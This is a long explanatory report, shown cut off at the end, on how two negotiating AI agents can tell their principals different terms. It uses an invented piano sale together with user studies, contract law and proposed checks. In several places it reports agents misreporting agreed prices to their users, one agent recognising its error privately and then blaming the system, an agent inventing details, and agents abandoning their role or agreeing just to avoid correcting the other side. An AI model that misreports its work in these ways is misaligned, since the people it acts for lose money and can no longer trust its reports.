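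Even people with a reason to check may not open the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot, and their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

People may also check less when a task seems simple. Participants testing *VizCopilot* (2025), a tool that shows which documents a workplace chatbot has drawn on, were less likely to check an answer when their request "felt" simple, and that feeling was often wrong. Selling a piano for one price on one day also feels simple, so the buyer and seller may not check what their agents report.

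#### Faults that nothing points to

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for other evidence. An experiment with a coding agent shows how much this can depend on whether a fault is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's code failed an automatic test and a comment pointed to the fault. In others, the code contained a fault but passed the test. The researchers had warned everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

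Participants easily identified the visible faults, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

False consensus resembles a silent fault, since the report arrives, looks complete and triggers no alarm. It is also harder to find, because the programmers had the full code and could test it, while Dana has only a sentence or two about a conversation she hasn't read.

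Seeing an agent fail once may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants found 12 of 24 silent faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, someone whose agent has just mishandled a sale might read the next report closely, then relax after one deal that goes well.

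#### Learning to distrust an adviser

People can learn which AI systems to distrust if they find out when the systems were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of their answers with an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly told some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

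When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The first of the four experiments had 123 participants after exclusions.

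A principal learns that an agent's report was inaccurate only when something in the deal goes visibly wrong. If Dana's agent misreports three sales and she never discovers the errors, she will see three successes and have more reason to trust its fourth report.

#### Does a confident report discourage checking?

People may be less likely to open the transcript when their agent's report sounds certain, and "Sold!" sounds more certain than "I think we have a deal, but he hasn't confirmed the price." *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements tracked the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after people stopped using the AI, and real-time feedback only partly reduced it. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show directly that a confident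 report stops people from opening the transcript.

Receiving any answer can also make people stop doubting when they should. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost never said "I don't know". They gave more wrong answers and felt surer of them. Having money at stake partly corrected this, which gives some reason to expect more care in a real sale. Before her agent reported, Dana would have correctly said that she didn't know whether the piano had sold.

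All these studies paired one person with one AI system. None gave two people conflicting accounts of the same conversation and measured how long they took to notice.

### Checking against the wrong source

Suppose Dana does decide to check. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents usually compared the AI's answer with another source, often a search engine or a website. Dana can't look up what Omar's agent agreed to on a website, but she can ask Omar, read the transcript or ask her own agent.

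The easiest way for Dana to check is to ask her own agent, but this gives her little new evidence. If she asks, "Are you sure about the 13th?", the agent may reread its own report and say yes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, and participants often accepted a single supporting source as enough.

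An AI-written explanation can be a poor aid to checking, even when that is its purpose. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared kinds of supporting information and found that people detected fewer errors when they had a language model's explanation. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with the full source document scored somewhat higher. A negotiation report is a summary whose source document is the transcript.

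Unlike the transcript, an agent's activity log may contain the agent's own description of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was using it to order pizza with two side dishes. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart on the restaurant's website contained only two.

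In another of their studies, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before. A log entry such as "Made offer, discussed pickup, closed deal" would likewise look sensible to Dana without showing that anyone had accepted $450.

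People may not read all of a long log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. Dana could read the six messages in the piano transcript in a minute, but she has no reason to open it.

### From Thursday to Saturday

If nobody checks, each person acts on their own agent's report until the mismatch comes out at the first event that involves them both and depends on a disputed term. The following table continues the invented example, with costs added for illustration.

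| Day | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 June | Reads that she has sold the piano for $450, and takes down her advert | Reads that he has bought it for $400, and hires two movers for Saturday at $120 |
| Friday 5 June | Turns away a buyer who offers $440, and pays a $50 deposit on a smaller piano that will arrive on the 14th | Spends $35 on straps and blankets, and gives his old keyboard to a neighbour |
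| Saturday 6 June | Stays at home, expecting nobody until the following weekend | Arrives at ten with the van, the movers and $400 in cash |

Dana can't let the piano go because her daughter's recital is six days away. Omar has spent $155, used up a favour to borrow the van and given away his keyboard. The other buyer may have found a different piano by now. If Dana takes $400 from Omar, she will have lost $40 by turning down the $440. She could also lose her deposit if the old piano is still there on the 14th. Whether either can recover any of this from the other is a legal question.

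They may still miss their disagreement about the price. Dana might apologize for the mix-up and agree to move the pickup to the 13th, and Omar might drive away before either of them mentions it. Fixing the date has given them a reason to believe that everything else is in order. When he returns a week later, having paid another $120 for movers, they discover that she expects $450.

Even when Dana and Omar discover the conflict, they don't immediately see its cause. Dana thinks Omar has turned up a week early and wants a discount, while Omar thinks Dana has gone back on the date and raised the price. Each has a written message from an agent that supports their side, so each may suspect the other person before suspecting their own agent.

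A friendly text in the meantime might not have helped. If Omar had written "See you Saturday!" on Thursday evening, Dana could have replied "See you then!" while thinking of the 13th. A text saying "See you tomorrow!" on Friday would have exposed the mistake before the movers left, but too late to save the $440 sale.

How soon they notice also depends on the order of events. If Omar had paid online on Thursday evening, Dana would have seen $400 arrive instead of the $450 she expected, and they could have sorted out the price before she turned anyone away. If both reports had named the 13th and Omar had been paying in cash, the price conflict would probably have stayed hidden for nine days, giving them longer to spend money and turn down alternatives.

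### Why a wrong date surfaces before a wrong price

When two people must meet but expect different dates, the conflict normally becomes apparent on the earlier date, because only one of them is there. If Dana had expected the 6th and Omar the 13th, she would have waited at home for a van that never came. She might have assumed he had backed out and sold the piano to someone else, and he would have learned of the problem when he arrived a week later.

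A date conflict is easier to miss when nobody has to meet. If a courier leaves a parcel on the doorstep on Tuesday and the buyer expected it on Thursday, the buyer will probably be pleased and not ask why it came early.

A price conflict can stay hidden until payment, and a small one can stay hidden even after that. Suppose the photographer in the earlier example expects $618 and her client expects $600. When the invoice for $618 arrives, the client may assume that the extra $18 is a card fee, or decide that it isn't worth an argument. Either way, she pays, and neither person learns that the agents reported different prices. A conflict over the date is harder to ignore, because the photographer has to be there on the day of the party.

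People are also more likely to question a difference that costs them money. A buyer who expected to pay $450 and is billed $400 may say nothing. But if agents tend to report the terms their own principals wanted, such favorable mismatches should be less common than ones that give somebody a reason to complain.

Some terms matter only later, or only if something goes wrong. The client may not find out that the fee didn't cover editing until the pictures arrive, weeks after the party. Two people can believe different things about who pays if the photographer cancels, and never find out because she doesn't cancel. Counting complaints will therefore underestimate how often false consensus occurs, especially when the gaps are small or concern terms that rarely matter.

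### Project Deal: a missed disadvantage and no reported clash

In Anthropic's Project Deal, people judged the work of agents that had traded real goods for them. The project ran for a week in December 2025, and the company published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend.

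The agents then posted items and haggled in Slack, a workplace chat program. They drew up and confirmed each deal without consulting the employees they represented. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees later met and exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference given the median price of $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

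The people on the losing side didn't seem to notice. After seeing the results of all four markets, but without knowing which one was real, participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus had made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

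People can look at what an agent has done for them and miss a real disadvantage. But both sides of the $35 ruby sale had the same figure, so no later event would have contradicted it. If they had had different prices, the conflict might have come out when the buyer paid.

The study also offers some reassurance, because Anthropic's account, including its footnotes, describes no failed exchange and no dispute over terms. One employee found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, but the agent had misjudged what he needed, not what the agents had agreed. In another deal, two agents arranged for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. One agent invented details, including a recent house move, but the people and the dog still met as planned.

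The absence of reported disputes doesn't prove there were none, and Anthropic doesn't say that every exchange succeeded. The design also removed the situations most likely to cause a dispute. Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought, so no buyer had to pay a seller an amount the seller might dispute. People exchanged their goods at a party, so most pairs had no separate pickup date to get wrong.

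The disadvantage that people missed also arose in a different market from the one where goods changed hands smoothly. That second market used only Opus, and no trade involving Haiku was carried out. Haiku 4.5 also misreported more often than any other model in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. Project Deal therefore can't show how many of its deals would have held up when the buyer and seller met.

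## What binds the two people when the difference comes out

When Dana and Omar discover that they expect different prices and dates, neither agent's report decides whether they have a deal. Under US and English law, a court would ask what the two sides communicated to each other. Neither person saw the report the other received, so the transcript would count for much more than either report.

### What the other side could reasonably understand

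Lawyers call this the objective test of agreement. A Missouri appeals court applied it in *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907), which Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints. After his one-year contract with a dry goods company ran out, Embry told the company's president he would quit at once unless he got another year. According to Embry, the president asked how his department was getting on, said "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him not to worry. By March, the company had dismissed him.

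The president denied Embry's account, and the trial judge told the jury that a contract required both men to have intended one. The appeals court disagreed. It held that if Embry's account was true, there was a contract as long as a reasonable person would have taken the president's answer as a yes and Embry did take it that way, whatever the president privately intended. The Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Field-Martin Company v. Fruen Milling* (1941), likewise held that a contract can exist even though the parties' minds never met.

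An agent's "Great, that works" could bind its principal in the same way, but only to what the other side could reasonably take it to mean. In the piano transcript, the other side couldn't reasonably take it to mean a sale at $400, because the price was still open.

Dana can't insist on $450 either. Omar's agent probably turned that offer down when it answered with $400. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, a rejection or counter-offer can end the power to accept the earlier offer. "Perfect, all set" came too late to accept the $450 offer.

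Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most US states' law on selling goods, a buyer and seller can make a binding deal before agreeing on a price, if both mean to. If they then fail to agree on one, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time of delivery. Omar could argue that "all set" showed this intention, and the other buyer's $440 offer would be some evidence of a reasonable price. But there is no contract if the two sides meant to be bound only once they had fixed the price. That seems more likely here, since the agents had spent four messages haggling over it.

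### Two Saturdays and two ships

The date fails for a different reason, because both agents did say yes to "Saturday". The English Court of Exchequer dealt with a similar ambiguity in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). The buyers agreed to buy 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless, but two ships of that name sailed from there, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one.

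The court took the buyers' account of what they meant as true and ruled for them. The judges gave no reasons. The case's best-known phrase, "no consensus ad idem" (no agreement on the same thing), came from the buyers' lawyer.

Section 20 of the Restatement contains a fuller rule for cases where two sides attach materially different meanings to what they said. The result depends on what each side knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning:

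| Who had reason to know of the other's meaning | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither side | No agreement |
| Both sides | No agreement |
| Only one side | The other side's meaning binds both |

Neither agent mentioned the recital or the van, so neither side had much reason to know which Saturday the other meant. If Dana's agent had written that the piano must stay until the recital on the 12th, Omar's side would have had reason to know she meant the 13th. Her date would then bind him, provided they had also agreed on a price. If instead only Omar's agent had mentioned a van booked for the 6th, his date would bind her.

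According to a Restatement comment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, two parties may have "entirely failed to agree, though each thought there was an agreement", which comes close to describing false consensus.

The same casebook includes *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), in which a landlord claimed $93,695.75 in back rent from a developer. They disagreed about whether their lease required him to start building on every lot or only to prepare the land. A North Carolina appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge hadn't decided what each side had reason to know. The landlord could win only if the developer had reason to know what she meant and she had no reason to know what he meant. If neither Dana nor Omar had reason to know what the other meant, whichever of them sued would probably lose.

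### How the four cases come out

The table applies these rules to the four combinations of transcript and reports. It assumes that each agent's messages count as its principal's own.

| Transcript | Reports | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Dana hears $450, Omar hears $400 | Usually no contract; if the conflict comes from words with two meanings, one side's meaning may bind both |
| No agreement | Both hear $425 | No contract yet, but Dana and Omar can make one by confirming $425 or going through with the sale |
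| Agreement on $425 | Dana hears $450, Omar hears $425 | A contract at $425, the price Omar heard |
| Agreement on $425 | Dana hears $450, Omar hears $400 | A contract at $425, which neither of them heard |

The result in the last row is defensible, though it may seem harsh, because each side could reasonably rely on the $425 in the transcript and neither could have known what the other's agent would report.

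A court can also bind people to a term that their agents never discussed. Suppose the photographer and her client have a contract for the party, but their agents said nothing about editing. Under section 204 of the Restatement, a court can supply a reasonable term if the missing one is essential to deciding their rights. That term may differ from what both agents reported.

### Once someone has paid or delivered

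Suppose Omar had paid $400 online, and Dana had seen the payment, said nothing and handed over the piano. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court can find that a contract exists when both sides act as if they have one. Dana would then struggle to claim another $50.

If Omar had taken the piano before they discussed the price, a court might treat it as a sale at a reasonable price. If it decided instead that they had never meant to be bound without a fixed price, Omar would have to return the piano, or pay its reasonable value if he couldn't, and Dana would have to return his money.

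One person's conduct alone carries less weight. Omar's arrival on 6 June with a van and $400 fits his version, but he was acting on his own agent's report. According to a Restatement comment, a party's conduct may be evidence against them, but "self-serving conduct is not entitled to weight".

Without a contract there is no breach, so Omar generally couldn't recover from Dana the $155 he spent on movers and supplies, and she couldn't make him cover the $440 sale she turned down. Courts sometimes compensate people who relied on a promise that never became a contract, but Dana's agent never clearly promised Omar the 6th, and his agent never promised her $450.

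### Why an agent's words count as its principal's

Dana probably can't escape a deal just because software made it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that 49 US states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The drafters explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

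The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describe a software agent as its user's tool. They also say that programs may one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to courts to adapt. Section 14 of the Act leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary law, so it can't turn a vague exchange between two agents into a sale at $450.

Section 10 covers errors in messages between the parties, and it is little help to Dana. A person can undo their own slip, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if the other side's electronic agent gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the slip promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. An electronic agent's own error doesn't qualify, so the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. The false report Dana received falls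 outside the section altogether, because it came from her own agent and never passed between the parties.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a template for their own laws. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties agreed on another way to attribute it. An unexpected result alone isn't enough to avoid attribution.

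Article 8, which is optional, stops one side from relying on an action that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected, if the first side knew or should have known that. Dana couldn't hold Omar to an offer of $40,000 for an ordinary piano, but she probably could hold him to an offer that was $50 too high, because nothing about it would look like a mistake.

UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide to the model law that the drafters considered a rule for determining what a person intends or knows when a system acts for them, but left the question to judges. The answer could matter a great deal under section 20. The agent that misreported the hats and the ball recognised its error in its private reasoning. If Omar's agent had privately noted that Dana meant the 13th and kept quiet, a court would have to decide whether Omar "knew" it too.

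### A trading program and an airline's chatbot

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the user of a program knew. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021), a serious error in Quoine's software gave B2C2 a windfall, and Quoine reversed the trades. A majority of the court held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2.

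The court considered what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trades. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of this.

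That approach suits a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, because a person chose the program's rules in advance. Nobody chose in advance what Dana's agent would write about Saturday. The trades also had definite prices, so the dispute was about whether a mistake could undo the trades, whereas the piano sale never had an agreed price.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline tried to avoid responsibility for the error. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes how a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as a tool, "an interactive component" of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded the passenger compensation for negligent misrepresentation, a claim about careless false statements that doesn't require a broken contract.

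The ruling gives Dana no claim against Omar, because her own agent misled her, whereas the airline's chatbot misled someone on the other side of a transaction. The ruling might help her more against the company that provides her agent, since that company's software gave false information to its own customer. That comparison is still loose, because the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy and the provider had no part in the piano sale.

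### Rulings and rules since 2025

No published ruling appears to have decided whether two conversing AI agents made a contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. In March 2026, a US federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts, and the ruling went to appeal. But PYMNTS reported that the dispute was about whether the agent could enter the accounts without Amazon's permission, so it didn't concern what the agent had agreed to.

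New legislation doesn't look close either. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the US model statute under an earlier name, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026). Their subjects include pets in divorce and cash payments, but not AI agents. UNCITRAL (2026) was combining its existing texts on electronic commerce into one.

Even with settled rules, courts may struggle to establish what happened. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* says that consent may be spread across a user's instructions, their standing settings and the agent's actions, which makes it harder to say what contract was formed. When two agents converse freely, a court may also have to look for consent in their conversation.

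### Who should bear the loss

One view is that principals should answer for their agents' mistakes. *Artificial acceptance*, by the UK law firm Cripps, argues that an AI system is an instrument and that people who use one must accept the risk. UNCITRAL starts from the same principle for businesses that use automated systems in trade. This rule protects the counterparty, who can read the agent's messages but not its instructions. Under it, if the agents agreed on $425, Omar shouldn't lose the piano because Dana's agent told her $450.

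The case for making the provider pay is that it is better placed than the user to prevent the error. Misreporting rates varied widely between the models that Pan and colleagues tested, and an ordinary user can't easily tell how reliable their own agent is. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a human agent owes legal duties to the principal. A principal misled by a careless human agent can therefore sue that agent, but software can't pay damages. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists product liability, contracts and statutes among the other ways to assign responsibility.

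The provider's contract may limit what a customer can recover. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240. That would cover Omar's $155, though hardly anyone would go to court over that amount. A business that had lost a large order would recover only a fraction of its loss.

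Third, each side could bear its own loss, which is roughly what happens when there is no contract and nobody sues a provider. This seems fair between Dana and Omar, because both agents contributed to the vague ending and neither person misled the other. But whoever spent money first then bears the loss, and the providers have little financial reason to make their agents' reports more accurate.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a court can settle matters between Dana and Omar without deciding what either provider owes its customer. UNCITRAL treats these as separate questions, and its model law leaves any claim against a provider to other law. Dana could therefore have to sell at $425 because her agent agreed to it, and still have a claim against the provider for telling her the price was $450. She would have to show that the false report cost her something, for example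 because it led her to turn down a better offer.

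## Checks that expose the mismatch, and what each one misses

Dana and Omar could have avoided their dispute if Dana's agent had sent one more message before closing: "To confirm, that's $450 in total, and Omar collects the piano on Saturday 13 June. Is that right?" Omar's agent, if it answered accurately, would have said no to both points.

In a read-back, one agent repeats the terms so that the other can correct them before they count as settled. Stronger checks tie acceptance to a numbered proposal, keep one record for both agents, draw each agent's report from that record, or show both principals the same text. No published study appears to have measured how much any of these checks reduces false consensus. The reasons to expect them to help come from how they work and from tests of related failures.

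### Reading the terms back

A read-back has to be more precise than the conversation it repeats. "So, $450 and Saturday?" would expose the disagreement about price but not the one about the date.

A read-back can also fail if the other agent agrees just to avoid making a correction. Omar's agent might answer "Yes, sounds right!" because a correction would spoil a friendly ending. The false consensus would then become a real agreement in the transcript, on $450 and 13 June, which could bind Omar even though his agent might still tell him $400 and the 6th.

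An agent can drop its role and begin to talk like the other side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a study of more than 2,500 conversations between agents, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's. In one case, a customer's agent proposed a room package as a hotel would, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

Such lapses occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, typically after seven or more turns. Telling agents whose interests they represented made lapses less common but didn't eliminate them. Requiring structured responses at chosen points reduced the rate to 9%. The study looked for lapses in the conversation and didn't compare what the two principals were told, but an agent in this state would be a poor judge of a read-back.

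Dana's agent could ask an open question, such as "What price and date do you have?", which gives Omar's agent less to agree with. Better still, each agent could submit its terms before seeing the other's, and a program could compare them, much as Lewis and colleagues did with pairs of people. Dana's agent would enter $450 and 13 June, Omar's would enter $400 and 6 June, and the program would report a conflict.

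### Accepting one numbered proposal

Suppose every offer has an identifying number and a full set of terms, and an agent can accept an offer only by giving its number. In the piano sale, the $450 offer from Dana's agent is proposal 3, and the $400 offer from Omar's agent is proposal 4. The reply "Great, that works" doesn't include a proposal number, so the software still lists the sale as open.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested a format of this kind, in which every acceptance must refer to a specific offer. Two Llama models each negotiated 30 times in free text, 30 times in the fixed format, and 30 times in the fixed format with a program that checked messages before delivery. Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in agreement. In free text, the agreement rate was about 97% for one model, after the audit described earlier, and 93.3% for the other.

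With 30 negotiations per group, the gap between 97% and 100% is a single negotiation. The study also counted agreements that a program could recognise, not false agreements that the format prevented. The message checker couldn't improve on 100%, but it made deal quality more consistent. The standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the best possible joint outcome that the agents achieved) fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other.

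Requiring an acceptance to reference an offer isn't enough by itself. The paper's example rules check turn numbers and totals, but none requires the accepted offer to be the other side's latest, so an agent could accept its own proposal, as one did in the free-text trials.

Messages can also cross. Omar's agent might accept proposal 3 just as Dana's agent replaces it with a new one at $475. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design for deals between organisations' agents, gives each revised offer its own record and ties each acceptance to a specific revision. Replacing an offer doesn't cancel an acceptance already on its way, so the software must first resolve what happened to the earlier revision. The design also stops a repeated message from creating a second reservation.

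A form can only settle the terms it includes. Fields for price and date would have helped Dana and Omar, but not the photographer and her client, who needed a field for editing. Offers in *From Conversations to Commitments* also specify units, conditional charges and cancellation terms, which could clarify what "$300 for Saturday and Sunday" means, though a list of terms written for hotel rooms would still leave out a recital.

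A neutral reader can suggest what the form left out. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, the language model that added missing terms to people's agreements raised their satisfaction with the result by 0.44 standard deviations and their ratings of fairness by 0.40. The experiment involved pairs of people and measured how they felt about the deal, so it doesn't show whether the extra terms prevented disputes.

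### Keeping one record for both sides

A shared record is a single statement of the terms that both sides confirm and both principals can read. For the piano, it might list $425 in cash, collection on Saturday 6 June, and each side's confirmation. Dana's and Omar's agents could then no longer keep different prices in their notes. In the WPP and Alkimi simulation, a single record removed nearly all mismatches, though largely because of how the simulation was designed.

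The two sides may not trust the same company to keep the record. *LLM-X* (2026) describes a message exchange for personal agents in which a central gateway checks that each offer has the right fields. *CoordX Types* (2026) objects that the receivers must trust the gateway. In its own system, each party signs its entries and checks the other's signatures itself, so Omar wouldn't have to rely on a record held by Dana's provider.

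A signature shows who made an entry, not whether they understood it. The LLM-X tests measured speed and message volume among 5 to 12 simple programs that stood in for language models, so they don't address understanding either.

The wording of a record matters as much as its security. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a contract as an external statement that all the agents can see and approve, and tries formats ranging from formal code-like terms to ordinary language. Ordinary language can express almost any term, including ambiguous ones such as "collection next weekend", which Dana and Omar could both confirm while preparing for different Saturdays.

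### Taking the report from the record

None of these checks stops Dana's agent from telling her the wrong price afterwards. To prevent that, a program has to write the report from the record rather than the agent's memory. After the original six messages, it would produce something like "No agreement. Latest price from your side: $450. Latest price from the other side: $400."

The agent can still explain the record wrongly. The user in the hats-and-ball game saw the correct terms, but the agent blamed the system and the user kept believing they had a better deal. The record should therefore appear in a part of the screen that the agent can't write to. Software could also warn the user when the agent's message contains a price or date that isn't in the record.

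The strongest of these checks is to show both principals the same text and wait for both to approve it. The principals can then use knowledge that the agents never shared. If the text lists 6 June, Dana will think of the recital even if her agent forgot it. In Project Deal, everyone saw the results before exchanging goods.

People can still read the same text differently. In the Peerless case, the buyers and seller had agreed on the same word, but two ships had that name. People can also fail to notice that the text leaves out a term, or approve the text without reading it.

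| Check | A vague "that works" | A term nobody raised | A false report to one principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Exposes it, unless the other agent goes along | Misses it | Misses it |
| Numbered acceptance | Doesn't count it as a yes | Catches it only if the form has a field for it | Misses it |
| Shared record | Doesn't count it as a yes, if confirmation must be explicit | Catches it only if the record has a field for it | Exposes it only if the principal opens the record |
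| Report taken from the record | Reports that the sale is still open | Same as the shared record | Prevents it, unless the agent explains the record wrongly |
| Same text shown to both principals | Both read that the sale is still open | Either person may notice the gap | Exposes it if they read the text |

### Asking an outsider to read the transcript

Another check, which needs no special format, is to have a model that has seen neither briefing read the conversation and list the terms that both sides accepted. Because it represents neither side, it has less reason to favor $450 or $400 as the agreed price of the piano. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, two such models almost always extracted the same terms, but the negotiations they read included formal offers.

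The choice of reader matters. Pan and colleagues tested four models as possible judges for their experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.90 out of 1 for spotting misbehaviour in individual turns, and the other three scored 0.46, 0.43 and 0.16. A cheap checker could therefore miss many false reports, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. The test measured how well a model found one agent's errors, not how many false agreements a check would prevent.

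### Why another "got it" never gives certainty

However many confirmations two agents exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived. Computer scientists explain this with the two generals problem, in which two generals camped on opposite sides of a city will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

The first general sends "Attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general replies but likewise won't attack without knowing that the reply arrived. The first general can confirm the reply with a third message, but can't know whether that message arrived.

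A longer exchange can't solve this. Suppose some finite plan guaranteed a joint attack, and take the version that needs the fewest messages to arrive. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it got through, so he must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, since the plan never lets one attack alone. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. If we kept removing messages, the generals would end up attacking without having communicated at all.

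The generals lack common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses (1990) explain in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level. They proved that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, and that messages that may go missing can't create it. Even guaranteed delivery isn't enough if nobody knows how long it takes.

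Dana and Omar can manage with less certainty than the generals, who lose the battle if one of them attacks alone. A seller who hasn't received a confirmation can wait an hour and ask again. Repeating a message also makes failure very unlikely. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of going missing, five attempts will all go missing about once in 10 billion times. LLM-X resends messages when no acknowledgement comes back.

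A shared record helps further if both sides agree in advance that the deal exists once the record holds both confirmations. If Dana hasn't heard yet, she can check the record. If she can't reach it, she knows she can't tell whether there is a deal, which is safer than believing in a deal at $450. The proof still applies, because her attempt to read the record can fail too, but a lost message now usually leaves people waiting instead of preparing for different deals.

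All six messages about the piano arrived, so lost messages didn't cause the mismatch. An acknowledgment of "Great, that works" would have confirmed only that the message arrived, not what the agents had accepted. Another "Perfect!" wouldn't have shown that either.

### What current agent protocols record

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over work. Google launched it in April 2025. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

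In A2A, one agent sends another a task, which moves through a set of states. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts nine, including "working", "input required" and "completed". None of them means that both sides have accepted the same terms. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "completed" to mean that the task finished successfully. If Omar's agent opened a task to buy the piano, Dana's agent could mark it "completed" after "Perfect, all set". The status would look official but reflect only one agent's view.

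A2A doesn't guarantee a full transcript either. An agent can ask for the message history, but the other side's server may return fewer messages than requested, so each side should keep its own copy. Developers can add what A2A lacks, because its messages can carry structured data and the standard allows extensions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes its numbered acceptances as one such extension.

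Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, comes closer to recording an agreement. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates version 0.2 to 28 April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the buyer is present:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which contains the details of the purchase.
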